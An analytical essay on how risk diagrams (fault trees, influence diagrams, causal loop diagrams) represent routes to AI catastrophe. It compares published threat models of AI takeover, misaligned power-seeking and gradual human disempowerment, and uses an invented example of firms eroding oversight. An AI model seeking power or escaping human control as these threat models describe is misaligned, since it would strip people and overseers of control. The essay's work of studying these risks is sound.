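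| Outcome | What happens | Needs misaligned AI? | Needs a society that depends on AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-rolling catastrophe | AI systems pursue poor stand-ins for what people want and send civilisation off course for good | Yes | Probably |
| Correlated automation failure | Misaligned systems that seek influence collectively take power from people | Yes | Probably |
| Extreme Moloch (after the essay *Meditations on Moloch*) | People use AI to pursue what they want, but competition between them destroys most of what they value | No | No |

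The MTAIR map gives gradual harm far more room than ASI-PATH did, but gradual disempowerment doesn't fit neatly into any of the three rows. In the account by Kulveit and colleagues, society comes to depend on AI, as in the first two rows, but every system may do exactly what its owner asked, as in the third. Their paper came out years after the MTAIR map, but the map still shows how a route can be left out because nobody drew that combination of conditions.

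The takeover branch also contains a slow route, which the team calls "economic takeover". A project outgrows everyone else, without seizing anything or attacking anyone, until it accounts for more than half of the world's GDP. Whether it gets that far depends on its starting size, its growth rate and how long its lead over rivals lasts. For example, a project that began with a thousandth of the rest of the world's output and doubled in relative size every year would need about ten years.

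The team treats half of world GDP as an upper bound on the advantage a project would need, since political manipulation can bring control much sooner. They point out that Hitler took over Germany without first acquiring half of its economy. People living through an economic takeover might find it hard to distinguish from gradual disempowerment. It belongs with the takeovers on the map because one project ends up in control.

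All three loss-of-control outcomes require that no project gains a decisive advantage. This stops the end nodes from overlapping, but it makes a slow loss of influence an alternative to takeover, when such a loss could also lead to one. The team admits that the logic is "more binary than we think is justified" and that the model leaves out recovery from a temporary loss of control.

### A chain of probabilities

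Members of the same project later built a probabilistic model based on a 2022 argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith about power-seeking AI. The argument has six steps, which are roughly as follows. People will be able to build AI systems that plan ahead and understand their strategic situation, and they will have strong incentives to do so. Aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that are still attractive to use. Some misaligned systems will seek power and do more than $1 trillion in damage. Their power-seeking will grow until they have permanently disempowered nearly everyone, and this will be an existential catastrophe.

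Each step has a probability conditional on the earlier steps being true, and multiplying the six probabilities gives the probability of the whole chain. If every step were 80 per cent likely, the result would be about 26 per cent.

Unlike Barrett and Baum, Carlsmith counts disempowerment as a possible catastrophe, but the chain allows only one kind of cause, misaligned AI. Someone who thought misaligned AI unlikely but expected people to lose control through competition and delegation would have to enter a low probability at the third step and would get a low total.

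Participants in a workshop on the model noticed a related problem with its intermediate stage, a trillion dollars of damage. That stage fits awkwardly with scenarios in which an AI seems well behaved and gains power by entirely legitimate means, as people keep delegating to it. They also warned that focusing on power-seeking systems can make survival look like a matter of avoiding takeover, when structural changes could also lead to catastrophe without any bad actor. The chain estimates the probability of one route to catastrophe, not the total risk from AI.

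### Six risks in one format

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) comes closer to what an expert model would need, because it shows misuse, takeover and gradual harm side by side in the same form. It aims to lay out concrete steps from today's AI to a catastrophe, so that developers and governments can see where to put safety measures.

For each of six risks, Chin names a hazard (a potential source of harm), an event and a consequence, then draws a flowchart of one example scenario. Chin also rates the risks on seven dimensions. The two most relevant here are whether the harm comes from one agent or from many interacting ones, and whether the path to it is linear. Non-linear paths have features such as feedback loops and cascades, and Chin notes that people often call the resulting risks structural.

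| Risk | Hazard | Event | Consequence | Agents and path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | AI with capabilities useful for such weapons | Release of a harmful agent | Mass injury and death | Single agent, linear |
| Cyber offence | AI able to mount cyberattacks | A cyberattack | Damage to infrastructure and supply chains, more conflict | Single agent, linear |
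| Sudden loss of control | Superintelligent AI | The AI makes bioweapons and builds drones | Human extinction | Single agent, linear |
| Gradual loss of control | AI with general capabilities | AI displaces human labour | Humans lose autonomy | Many agents, non-linear |
| Environmental risk | Energy-hungry data centres | Growing use of carbon-intensive energy | Environmental harm | Agents vary, linear |
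| Geopolitical risk | An unstable geopolitical environment | "Could be triggered by any event" | International conflict and war | Agents vary, non-linear |

The format suits the first three risks because each has an identifiable event, with safety measures placed before or after it. In the biological scenario, a malicious person uses an AI design tool to help design, produce and release a pathogen, and each step is a place to intervene.

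The event column doesn't fit the last three rows well. Chin concedes this for environmental risk, writing that "there is no single event that triggers the harm" because the harm builds up continuously. Chin still lists growing energy use as the event. Chin doesn't repeat the concession for gradual loss of control, but it applies there too, since the displacement of human labour could go on for decades. Chin also describes that risk as lacking "a single defining event".

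The geopolitical case is even harder to fit into the format. Chin finds the hazard and the event harder to identify here because the harm is a second-order effect, one that follows from another effect. Countries race to develop AI, the race raises tension, and the tension leads to war. A capable AI can do good as well as harm, but an unstable world is already undesirable, so the supposed source of harm is itself a harm. Small triggers can then escalate unpredictably. If any event could go in the event slot, the reader learns only that the trigger hardly matters. That may be the main point about a structural risk, but an event slot conveys it poorly.

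Chin based the flowchart for gradual loss of control on the scenario by Kulveit and colleagues, specifically on the transition to an economy dominated by AI. As Chin describes the chart, capable AI comes into widespread use, people lose economically viable jobs, and they can no longer afford what they need to survive. Much of the original scenario is missing from that account:

| Mechanism in the original scenario | In Chin's account of the chart? | Could a chart without loops show it? |
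|---|---|---|
| Capable AI comes into wide use | Yes | Yes |
| People lose their jobs | Yes | Yes |
| People cannot afford necessities | Yes, as the outcome | Yes |
| Households have less to spend, so firms have less reason to serve them | No | Yes |
| AI systems take over decisions about hiring and investment | No | Yes |
| Governments have less need of taxpayers, officials and soldiers | No | Yes |
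| Ideas spread without the help of people | No | Yes |
| Competition pushes firms to hand work to AI | No | Partly: each handover also adds to the pressure on rivals |
| Profits pay for lobbying that speeds up the replacement of workers | No | No: the extra profit pays for more lobbying |

The remaining mechanisms describe mass unemployment, which is part of the scenario, but Kulveit and colleagues were mainly concerned that people would lose power over institutions that no longer need them.

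The consequence also changes, from lost autonomy in Chin's three-part summary to poverty in the flowchart. Kulveit and colleagues distinguished these harms as relative and absolute disempowerment.

The difference affects the remedy. Chin argues that early intervention is hard because people want generally capable AI, and so recommends managing how AI enters society and ensuring that people's social and economic needs are met. A universal basic income would prevent the poverty at the end of the flowchart, but it could still leave people with less autonomy.

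Chin also treats two gradual routes as one. Chin defines gradual loss of control as Kasirzadeh's accumulative route, which includes a triggering event, but the flowchart shows the route described by Kulveit and colleagues, which needs no trigger.

The historical parallel fits the definition better than the flowchart does. On 6 May 2010, after one large order and a wave of selling by high-frequency algorithms, leading US share indices fell and recovered in less than half an hour, briefly wiping out almost $1 trillion. Chin argues that this "Flash Crash" took minutes, but the move to automated trading behind it had taken years. The crash is good evidence that a slow build-up can stay hidden until something goes wrong. It provides little evidence about a process that never produces a crash, and, as Chin acknowledges, nobody lost their life or autonomy in it.

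Chin had the opposite difficulty with sudden loss of control. Arguments for this risk usually present catastrophe as the default result of building a superintelligence, without setting out the physical steps. Chin took the steps, including the bioweapons and drones, from *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues. The most vivid event in the table therefore comes from fiction, while the event in the gradual row reduces a long and detailed account to four words about labour.

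Chin acknowledges some of these limits. Each flowchart represents one scenario and is not meant to cover the other ways a risk could unfold. For non-linear risks in general, Chin recommends a different technique, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, an engineering method that looks for inadequate control over how a system's parts interact. But the paper uses the same kind of flowchart for all six of its risks.

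### Two routes that can worsen each other

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a "failure-mode analysis" published in October 2026, Sienicki and Sienicki give gradual disempowerment its own route and endpoint. They wanted to separate claims that people tend to bundle together, so that evidence for one step in an argument isn't mistaken for evidence for the whole argument. They don't estimate probabilities.

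The analysis has three endpoints: human extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which recovery is impossible, and permanent disempowerment, in which people may be alive and prosperous but have lost all meaningful influence and any realistic way to regain it. Two broad routes lead to them. Slightly simplified, they are:

- **Through a catastrophe:** hazardous AI process → harm in the real world → spread → failed intervention → catastrophe on the scale of civilisation → failed recovery → permanent endpoint
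- **Through gradual loss of agency:** handover of important decisions to AI → weaker human agency → no realistic way to restore it → permanent disempowerment

They then show how to count both. Let C be a civilisation-scale catastrophe involving AI, E any of the three endpoints, and Q the chance of avoiding all three if C happens. The total probability is:

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a catastrophe is 10 per cent and the chance of avoiding a permanent endpoint afterwards is 80 per cent. The first term is then 10 per cent times 20 per cent, or 2 per cent. If the chance of reaching an endpoint without a catastrophe is 3 per cent, the total is 5 per cent, and leaving out the second term would miss more than half of the risk. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that nobody may drop this term without explicitly assuming it is zero. Treating ASI-PATH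 as a map of all existential risk from AI would amount to making that assumption.

The two terms never overlap, but the causes behind them can affect each other. Reliance on AI can leave people less able to stop a catastrophe. An organisation may keep the legal right and the physical means to switch a system off, yet hesitate because it has no workable alternative. A catastrophe can also speed up disempowerment. A government that had lost many of its officials in a disaster might hand their work to AI and never take it back. Allowing for these effects improves on the MTAIR map, where the two kinds of outcome exclude each other.

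The two routes influence each other, so they form a loop. Sienicki and Sienicki draw loops for infrastructure failures, where a communications breakdown slows repairs and the delay prolongs the breakdown. They explain that the arrows represent processes that interact over time, not a return to an earlier event. But they draw their basic chain for gradual disempowerment as a straight line.

That chain also has little detail. For misalignment, misuse, organisational failure and competition, Sienicki and Sienicki list the factors that matter. Misuse, for example, depends on what the AI can do, what it has access to, how harmful the misuse is and how weak the safeguards are. All four lists feed into a combined score for catastrophe. They give no such list for gradual disempowerment, and their scheme includes competition only as a cause of catastrophe, even though they write that it can contribute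 to either route. In their account, people delegate because AI seems more capable, efficient or reliable, but they say little about wages, taxes or the other things that make institutions need people.

They do offer a good test for one of the missing nodes. They ask whether people could reverse a delegation in practice, which they argue depends on whether people still have the knowledge, resources and organisation to manage without the AI. A researcher could investigate that in a hospital or a tax office much more easily than they could observe "human influence".

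Requiring permanence is more of a problem for a diagram meant for the public. The requirement makes sense in a study of existential risk, and Sienicki and Sienicki are right that failure to recover by some date doesn't prove that recovery is impossible. But if people lost all say over their government for sixty years and then regained it, no endpoint would have occurred under these definitions, although many people would have lived most of their lives without political influence. An expert model that included only permanent losses would have no outcome node for an interviewee worried about a temporary loss like this.

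### Notation, endpoint or interest?

Barrett and Baum's fault tree leaves out the gradual route because of its endpoint, not its notation. They could have written "people permanently lose influence over the economy and the state" at the top and used the same gates underneath. They chose takeover because it had already received so much attention from scholars and the public. Jedlička describes gradual scenarios as a recent class, in contrast to conventional accounts of rapid takeover such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom's from 2014. Parts of ASI-PATH draw heavily on Bostrom's account.

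A fault tree would still have handled gradual disempowerment badly in one respect. Barrett and Baum used only yes-or-no variables, but influence declines gradually, so someone would have had to decide when it counts as lost. The MTAIR team similarly complained that their outcomes were too discrete. This limitation comes from the notation as they used it, and an influence diagram can avoid it because its nodes can also hold quantities.

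In Chin's case, the cause is partly the three-part summary, which requires an event even when the risk doesn't have one. But the format doesn't explain why households' spending and governments' need for taxpayers were left out, since a few more boxes would have held them. Chin chose to illustrate only the economic part of the scenario. Chin also treated the capabilities of AI models as the hazard for most of the risks, partly because AI companies already test for those. This is a sensible starting point for deciding what a developer should check before releasing a model, but it is less suitable for a harm that arises from what firms and governments do with models that work as intended.

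Someone drawing a new expert model could therefore restore most of the missing mechanisms by adding boxes and choosing an end node that includes lost influence as a harm. This would not work for the reinforcing processes, because an influence diagram cannot contain paths that loop back on themselves. Ordinary flowcharts allow such loops, so Chin could have drawn one in which profits pay for lobbying and lobbying brings more profits.

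## Can a diagram without loops show a process that reinforces itself?

Suppose two firms sell AI services, and in every period each firm sets the oversight of its own systems at 90 per cent of its rival's level in the period before. Both start at 100. Their oversight falls to 90, then 81, then 72.9, and after ten periods it is about 35. The numbers are illustrative, and real firms have other reasons to cut oversight too. But each firm's cuts lead the other to cut further, so the process reinforces itself.

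An influence diagram can't contain a closed loop, so it can't show a self-reinforcing process in the obvious way, as two nodes with an arrow in each direction. Anyone drawing an expert model has to redraw the process without a loop, omit the feedback, or use another notation.

### Why influence diagrams forbid loops

*Influence Diagrams*, an appendix to the *Handbook of Decision Analysis*, gives "No Loops" as the first of its three rules. The rule follows from how the diagram's probabilities are calculated, which is by multiplying each node's probability given its parents.

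To assess these probabilities one at a time, an analyst needs an order in which parents always come before their children. Shachter's procedure for finding one is to pick a node that has no parents, add it to the list, delete the arrows that leave it, and repeat. In the radon diagram, an analyst could start with the soil gas and would finish with lung cancer. In the two-firm loop, A and B are each other's parents, so the analyst has no node to start with.

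Multiplying anyway gives nonsense. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose each firm's oversight is either high or low, and each firm has a 90 per cent chance of matching the other:

| Firm A | Firm B | P(A given B) × P(B given A) |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 |
| High | Low | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 |
| Low | High | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 |
| Low | Low | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 |
| Total | | 1.64 |

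The probabilities of all the possible cases should add up to 1.

Baier, Dubslaff and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Cycles in Bayesian Networks*, look instead for joint probabilities that agree with every node's table. This example has exactly one such set: 45 per cent for both high, 45 per cent for both low, and 5 per cent for each mixed case. But they show that a loop can also have no solution or infinitely many. If A always copied B while B always did the opposite of A, no set of probabilities would fit. If each firm always copied the other, the two would always match, but any probability of both being high would fit.

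Bongers, Peters and colleagues (2016) set out a general theory of causal models with loops in *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models*. They warn that a model with exactly one solution may have none or several after an intervention. This is a difficulty for a diagram meant to support advice about what to do.

A defender of the rule could reply that loops are unnecessary. Shachter points out that a loop-free diagram can represent any joint probability distribution, and McNaught writes in *Influences and Connections Between System Dynamics and Decision Analysis* that "logically, they are not required". The example supports them up to a point. If a single arrow runs from A to B, A has an even chance of high oversight, and B has a 90 per cent chance of matching A, the probabilities are the same 45, 45, 5 and 5 per cent.

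The single arrow gives the wrong result when someone intervenes. If a regulator forced B to keep its oversight high, A's chance of high oversight would stay at 50 per cent in the one-arrow diagram but rise to 90 per cent in the process as described. So the reply works for prediction, but advice about a hazard needs arrows that show causes.

### Unrolling the loop in time

Shachter deals with such loops by spreading them over time, using the example of prices and quantities. A high crop price encourages farmers to plant more, and the bigger harvest then brings the price down. A diagram with one node for price and one for quantity would have a loop. Shachter instead draws a sequence of prices and quantities, in which this year's price affects next year's harvest, which affects next year's price. The arrows can't form a loop because later events can't affect earlier ones.

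Unrolling the diagram gives each of the two firms a node for every period from 0 to 10, or 22 nodes in all. A's eleven nodes sit in a row above B's, and 20 arrows run diagonally between the rows, each from one firm's oversight in one period to the other firm's oversight in the next. The two nodes for period 0 have no parents, so an analyst can start there and work forward.

An analyst short of space might instead collapse the whole process into three nodes: competition → less oversight → loss of control.

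| Version | Size | What it shows | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop | 2 nodes, 2 arrows | Each firm's oversight affects the other's | How fast oversight changes, and whether it rises or falls |
| Unrolled chain | 22 nodes, 20 arrows | The order of events, period by period | That every arrow represents the same rule, and what happens after period 10 |
| Collapsed chain | 3 nodes, 2 arrows | The direction of change and a bad outcome | That the firms respond to each other and keep doing so |

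The collapsed chain would fit beside a short path for misuse, but it adds a claim that the example doesn't support. The numbers don't show whether people would lose control, or at what level of oversight. Because "less oversight" appears only once, a reader could also take it for a single decision that could be fixed with one correction.

The arrows in the unrolled chain form two separate zigzags, one running from A to B to A and the other from B to A to B. A reader could mistake them for two unrelated processes. The zigzags would join if each firm's oversight also depended on its own previous level, as it might if hiring or dismissing reviewers took time, but this would require another 20 arrows.

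Unrolling also forces the analyst to decide how long each influence takes. As Baier and colleagues explain, the analyst needs to delay only enough arrows to break every loop, and the choice of arrows can change the answer. Suppose B reacts to A within the same period and only A's reaction takes a period. The two-node loop is the same, but A's oversight falls to about 12 after ten periods instead of 35. An expert who was sure that the firms copied each other might not know which version was closer to the truth.

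The length of a period matters too. *Physics-constrained differentiable causal discovery of constitutive mechanisms through boundary value problems* (Kraus, 2026) uses unrolling to model materials in which damage and stress affect each other. It allows feedback between a material's internal states as long as every loop passes through a time lag.

One loop in that work has no lag. Damage to a plate changes the stress in it, which changes how the plate deforms, which changes the damage, all at once. Kraus can cut this loop while learning the model, because the deformation has been measured. But to predict how the plate would behave in a new climate, Kraus has to solve for stress, deformation and damage together. Two firms that adjusted to each other every week would cause the same difficulty in a diagram with yearly periods.

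Shorter periods would help, but twenty years in monthly steps would take 482 nodes for the two firms alone. *Gene regulatory network inference* (2018), a survey of methods for working out which genes affect one another, notes that putting every process on essentially the same time scale can be a serious restriction. Firms might change their oversight within weeks, while a legislature takes years to respond and a profession takes decades to lose its skills. A monthly diagram would then repeat the slow variables hundreds of times with hardly any change.

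Sometimes the order of events is unknown. Baier and colleagues give the example of COVID-19, which causes fever, while fever might also weaken the immune system and make infection more likely. If the studies don't record which came first, an analyst who imposes an order may get spurious results. Experts could face the same problem with AI if they believed both that delegating to it weakens people's skills and that weaker skills lead people to delegate.

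### Adding a legal floor and a response to incidents

Now suppose a law forbids either firm to let its oversight fall below 60. As a separate variation, suppose there is no such law, but an incident happens whenever oversight is below 70. Under public pressure, each firm then sets its next level 20 points above its rival's present level instead of 10 per cent below it. These are the results for each firm:

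| Period | No restraint | Legal floor of 60 | Response to incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 2 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| 3 | 72.9 | 72.9 | 72.9 |
| 4 | 65.6 | 65.6 | 65.6 (incident) |
| 5 | 59.0 | 60 | 85.6 |
| 6 | 53.1 | 60 | 77.0 |
| 7 | 47.8 | 60 | 69.3 (incident) |
| 8 | 43.0 | 60 | 89.3 |
| 9 | 38.7 | 60 | 80.4 |
| 10 | 34.9 | 60 | 72.4 |

With the floor, competition drives oversight down to the legal minimum of 60 and no further. Whether that is dangerous depends on whether 60 is enough, which is a question for safety engineers. A floor of 30 would have had no effect in these ten periods, although its diagram would have the same nodes and arrows.

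The floor can also protect oversight at a firm it doesn't cover. If the law applied only to A, A would stop at 60 and B would settle at 54, because B would still set its level at 90 per cent of A's. The loop and the unrolled chain both contain the path from the law through A to B. The collapsed chain has only one node for oversight, so it can't distinguish a law that covers one firm from one that covers both. The result depends on a rule under which A never loses customers to its less careful rival, and a real regulator couldn't count on that.

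The response to incidents changes the conclusion more. Oversight falls, jumps back and falls again instead of declining steadily, and after ten periods it is about twice as high as it would have been without the response. Jedlička complained that the gradual scenarios lacked this kind of counter-force. If the law and the response both applied, the law's floor would never take effect, because the firms would always react before reaching it.

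But this depends on people responding in time and on something going visibly wrong. If the first response came three periods later, oversight would fall to about 48 before it recovered. In the account by Kulveit and colleagues, people could lose influence without any single event that alarms them, so a diagram that included the response without its trigger would be too reassuring.

These additions are small in a drawing that allows loops. The law adds one node and two arrows. The incident response adds one node and four arrows, since both firms' oversight affects incidents and incidents affect both firms. In the unrolled chain, the law adds one node and 20 arrows, and the incident response adds 10 nodes and 40 arrows. With both, the chain has 33 nodes and 80 arrows.

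The collapsed chain can't include the incident response in its present form, because an arrow from "less oversight" to "incident" and another back to oversight would close a loop. The analyst would have to draw oversight twice, before and after the incident, as the radon diagram does with gas concentration before and after a repair. That would show one recovery but not the repeated falls in oversight that follow.

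### Dynamic Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is an influence diagram that contains only uncertain quantities, and a dynamic Bayesian network is a compact way to write an unrolled Bayesian network. *Causal Discovery and Prediction* (2023) defines dynamic Bayesian networks with two kinds of arrow. An arrow marked "+1" runs from a variable in one period to a variable in the next, while an unmarked arrow connects variables in the same period. The unmarked arrows must not form a loop, but the marked ones may.

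Showing the two firms then takes only two nodes and two arrows, each marked "+1". The drawing represents a chain with no loops and no fixed end, even though it looks like the forbidden loop.

The notation has long been useful for systems where feedback is common. *A Structurally and Temporally Extended Bayesian Belief Network Model* (2013) uses a related form to show how glucose makes the pancreas release insulin, which then lowers glucose. A simple network can hardly represent such a loop unless it has reached equilibrium. Following the variables over time removes that requirement, which matters for AI risks because the worrying processes are the ones that don't reach equilibrium.

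Lumina's *Simple influence diagram* describes a loop in which a marketing budget raises market share, which raises revenue, which pays for a bigger marketing budget. According to *Draw arrows*, Lumina's influence diagram software, Analytica, allows a loop only if a variable in it depends on another with a time lag, and it shows that dependence as a gray arrow. Someone drawing an expert model of AI risk could treat the loop between profits and lobbying the same way, with one gray arrow and a short note explaining it.

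Another option is to draw just two neighbouring periods. *Deriving a Stationary Dynamic Bayesian Network from a Logic Program* converts loops into such a "two-slice" network. Here it would have four nodes, showing each firm's oversight now and in the next period. It contains no loop, as the usual rule requires, but the reader has to understand that the step repeats. The relationships between one period and the next must also be the same at every step, so a law that came into force in period 5 would need its own node.

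The compact versions lose some information. *Time-dependent mediators in survival analysis* (2023) describes "rolled" and "unrolled" graphs of the same process and notes that different unrolled graphs can produce the same rolled one. With plain gray arrows, for example, firms that respond to last month's oversight look the same as firms that respond to last year's.

### Causal loop diagrams and their critics

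Causal loop diagrams come from system dynamics, the study of how a system's structure makes it change over time. McNaught notes that system dynamics and decision analysis independently came up with the name "influence diagram" for different charts. Influence diagrams in decision analysis cannot contain loops, whereas those in system dynamics are built around them. A researcher who asked experts from both fields for an influence diagram of AI risk could get two incompatible drawings.

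Each arrow in a causal loop diagram has a label for its direction of effect, often "S" for same and "O" for opposite. A loop with an even number of "O" arrows is reinforcing, and a loop with an odd number is balancing. *Extending the Machine Learning Abstraction Boundary* (2020) gives lending as an example. Borrowers who repay their loans get better credit scores, which bring them more loans. They can then repay those loans too. The notation can also mark where an effect takes time.

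For the two firms, both arrows would have an "S", and the loop between them would have an "R" for reinforcing. Adding incidents would create a balancing loop, with an "O" arrow from oversight to incidents, because more oversight means fewer incidents, and an "S" arrow back, because more incidents lead to more oversight.

Some of the strongest criticism of causal loop diagrams comes from within system dynamics. Richardson's *Problems in Causal Loop Diagrams Revisited* criticizes the labels on the arrows. Its example is an epidemic in which infections move people from the healthy population to the sick one. The arrow from infection rate to healthy people is usually labeled "opposite", which implies that the healthy population rises when the infection rate falls. But when infections slow down late in the epidemic, the healthy population keeps falling, only more slowly.

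But an infection rate is a flow, and a population is a stock, which flows fill or drain. Richardson argues that every loop in a complete model contains a stock, so at least one "S" or "O" label in every loop will be wrong. A plus or minus sign works better because it can also mean "adds to" or "subtracts from". The objection doesn't apply to the arrows between the two firms, but only because each firm sets its level anew based on its rival's. It would apply if the nodes were "reviewers dismissed this year" and "reviewers employed", because fewer dismissals would not mean that the firm had more reviewers than before.

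Schaffernicht, in *Causality and diagrams for system dynamics*, goes further and would ban causal loop diagrams from teaching. Schaffernicht argues that a system's behaviour, meaning how its quantities change over time, is what matters, and that even accurately labelled diagrams show only its structure. Once several loops interact, not even an expert can explain that behaviour to a client without a simulation. Sterman (2002), in *All Models Are Wrong*, likewise argues that people need formal models and simulations to test their ideas about feedback and delay.

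In the two-firm example, the cuts shrink from 10 points in the first period to less than 4 in the tenth, even though the "R" on the loop suggests a runaway process. If each firm matched its rival exactly, oversight would stay at 100. If each aimed to be 10 per cent more careful than its rival, oversight would reach about 259 by the end of the tenth period. All three cases have the same two nodes, the same "S" arrows and the same "R".

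This is a good reason not to print a causal loop diagram alone in a leaflet and expect readers to work out what will happen. They would learn more about the law and the incident response from a small graph of the three columns in the table above than from any arrow diagram.

Schaffernicht's criticism is a weaker objection to using a causal loop diagram as an expert model. He accepts that the diagrams may help explore what people believe about the causes of a situation, which is close to what a mental-models interviewer does. The criticism also applies to the influence diagrams that risk communicators usually draw, since they leave out the numbers too. An unrolled chain without its levels shows that each firm affects the other ten times, but not whether the effect raises or lowers oversight.

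### What the notation rules out, and what it makes expensive

An influence diagram can represent a reinforcing process if the steps of the process take time and the analyst chooses a last period. Its nodes' probability tables can also include the legal floor, the threshold for an incident and the strength of the response. The diagram gets larger with each added period or actor. Showing ten firms that all watch one another over ten periods would take 110 nodes and 900 arrows.

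Influence diagram notation can't show variables that determine each other at the same moment, except by leaving out one direction of influence or replacing the loop with the result it settles into. It also can't show a loop as a single object, because unrolling turns it into a series of separate events.

That second limit would affect the coding of interviews. An interviewee might say, "Once one company cuts corners the others have to, and then it just keeps going." A coder with a causal loop diagram could match this to both arrows and to the "R". With an unrolled chain, the coder would have 20 arrows but none for "it just keeps going". With the collapsed chain, the coder would tick "competition" and "less oversight", and the record would look the same as if the interviewee thought the firms had cut their oversight once and stopped.

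## How can a diagram show slow accumulation and failures with a shared cause?

Human influence could shrink without any feedback. Suppose an index of it, which is invented here because no real one exists, starts at 100 and falls by 3 per cent a year as software takes over a few more decisions from people each year. The index would be about 74 after ten years and 54 after twenty, and it would drop below half its starting value in year 23. This process has no loop to unroll, but whoever draws the diagram still has to decide what to write in the box for human influence.

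### Events and quantities

An event node records whether something happens, such as an attack on the power grid, and a quantity node records how much of something there is, such as radon in a basement. Shachter assumes that every node has a finite set of possible values, though most of his results extend to continuous quantities. A diagram could therefore represent the index as a number or as one of four bands (75 to 100, 50 to 75 and so on).

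An event node represents the index poorly. Suppose the node is "people lose their influence" and counts as true once the index is below 50. It stays false from year 1 to year 22, while people lose nearly half of their influence. It becomes true in year 23, when the index falls only from 51.2 to 49.6, less than in any earlier year. Survey designers using this node would ask people whether they expect to lose their influence, but it would be more useful to ask how much they expect to lose and how quickly.

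A quantity node must also have a precise definition. Decision analysts check this with a "clarity test", to see whether a clairvoyant who knew every fact about the future could state the node's value without asking what the analyst meant. "Average radon concentration in the living room next year" passes. "Human influence" fails, because a clairvoyant who knew about every vote, strike and purchase would still have to ask how to weigh them. "Share of tax assessments that an official checks before they go out" passes, but it covers only a small part of what people worry about.

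Shachter's diagram of handwriting recognition, the task of inferring letters from pen strokes, has a row of nodes for the true letters, each with an arrow to a node for its strokes. An expert model could have a similar row for human influence in successive periods, with arrows to indicators that researchers can measure, such as the share of tax assessments that are checked. Readers would see that the indicators are imperfect evidence of influence. But the row would not define influence, so two experts could agree on every arrow and still mean different things by the word.

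### Where to put a threshold

People who have to act on a quantity usually want a line that tells them when. The year in which the invented index crosses a line depends on where the line is and how fast the index falls:

| Yearly fall | Below 75 | Below 50 | Below 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent | Year 15 | Year 35 | Year 69 |
| 3 per cent | Year 10 | Year 23 | Year 46 |
| 4 per cent | Year 8 | Year 17 | Year 34 |

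Measurement error makes the date even less certain. With a fall of 3 per cent a year, an error of up to 3 points either way could produce a reading below 50 as early as year 21 or above 50 as late as year 24.

A threshold is easiest to defend when crossing it changes something else. If a tax office needs 40 trained officials to run without its AI, a drop from 41 to 39 matters more than a drop from 81 to 79. The office could test that number by switching the AI off for a day. Other thresholds are compromises. The EPA advises people to fix their homes if radon reaches 4 picocuries per litre of air, but warns that no level is known to be safe. Specialists can estimate how many cancers each level causes, but choosing a threshold also depends on what repairs cost and how much risk people will accept.

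Specialists have even less authority to say how much influence people should have over their economy and government. If researchers set the threshold at half, they make a political judgement for everyone they interview.

Even a technical threshold can be hard to apply. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for the risk that its models automate AI research and development (R&D). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the company's case in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

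METR also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 times with other companies' models included. The value of an event node for "progress has doubled" would therefore depend on which analysis the researchers chose.

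Experts also disagree about how to convert one quantity into another. Anthropic estimated that AI would double overall progress only if it boosted staff productivity roughly ten times as much as the company had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this. Its author thinks that speeding up researchers' labour 40-fold would far more than double progress, and guesses that a 5-fold speed-up would be enough to double it. The post also cites another model, which implies that doubling progress would take a speed-up of about 8-fold.

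Outsiders can't easily settle such disputes. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative, to protect information that could help other developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. A node that relied on it could pass the clarity test even though the public couldn't check it.

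### A share of research as a measure of influence

Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI R&D work in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, Engadget). A quantity node could show this rise of more than 25-fold, whereas an event node for "AI leads most of the work" would have hidden it, because the event would have been false in both months.

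The 26 per cent figure is a limited measure of lost influence because Claude led the work under human supervision, and people who choose a project's goals and can stop it still have a good deal of control over it. The estimate also relied on ratings from Anthropic's own models. In Shachter's method, an analyst who isn't sure of a reported value adds a separate node for the report and treats only the report as known. The 26 per cent would then be imperfect evidence of Claude's share of the work.

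Claude's share of projects can also rise without people doing any less. If people led 100 projects in both February and August, and Claude led 35 new ones in August, Claude's share would be 26 per cent. The research of a single AI company can't represent the economy, let alone culture or the state.

The kind of work people hand over to AI also matters. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* proposes a common list of research tasks, modeled on the US government's database of occupations. Such a list could separate "writing experiment code" from "deciding what experiment to run next". People who handed over only the coding would keep more influence than people who handed over the same number of hours of choosing experiments.

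*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes several metrics because existing data may not show whether people's ability to oversee AI research is keeping pace with it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* puts the share of AI-led research beside measures of oversight and of how the company allocates computing power. An expert model could draw arrows from both "work that AI leads" and "quality of oversight" to "people's control over AI research", so that a rise in AI-led work would not automatically mean a loss of control. The data for such nodes may be thin. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that public evidence depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

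### One cause, several failures

Shachter describes a security system with an intrusion sensor and a motion sensor. The system works as long as its master control and at least one sensor work, so it can survive a fault in either sensor. But both sensors share a power supply, and if that fails, both sensors stop working. An earthquake or a fire could also knock out several parts at once.

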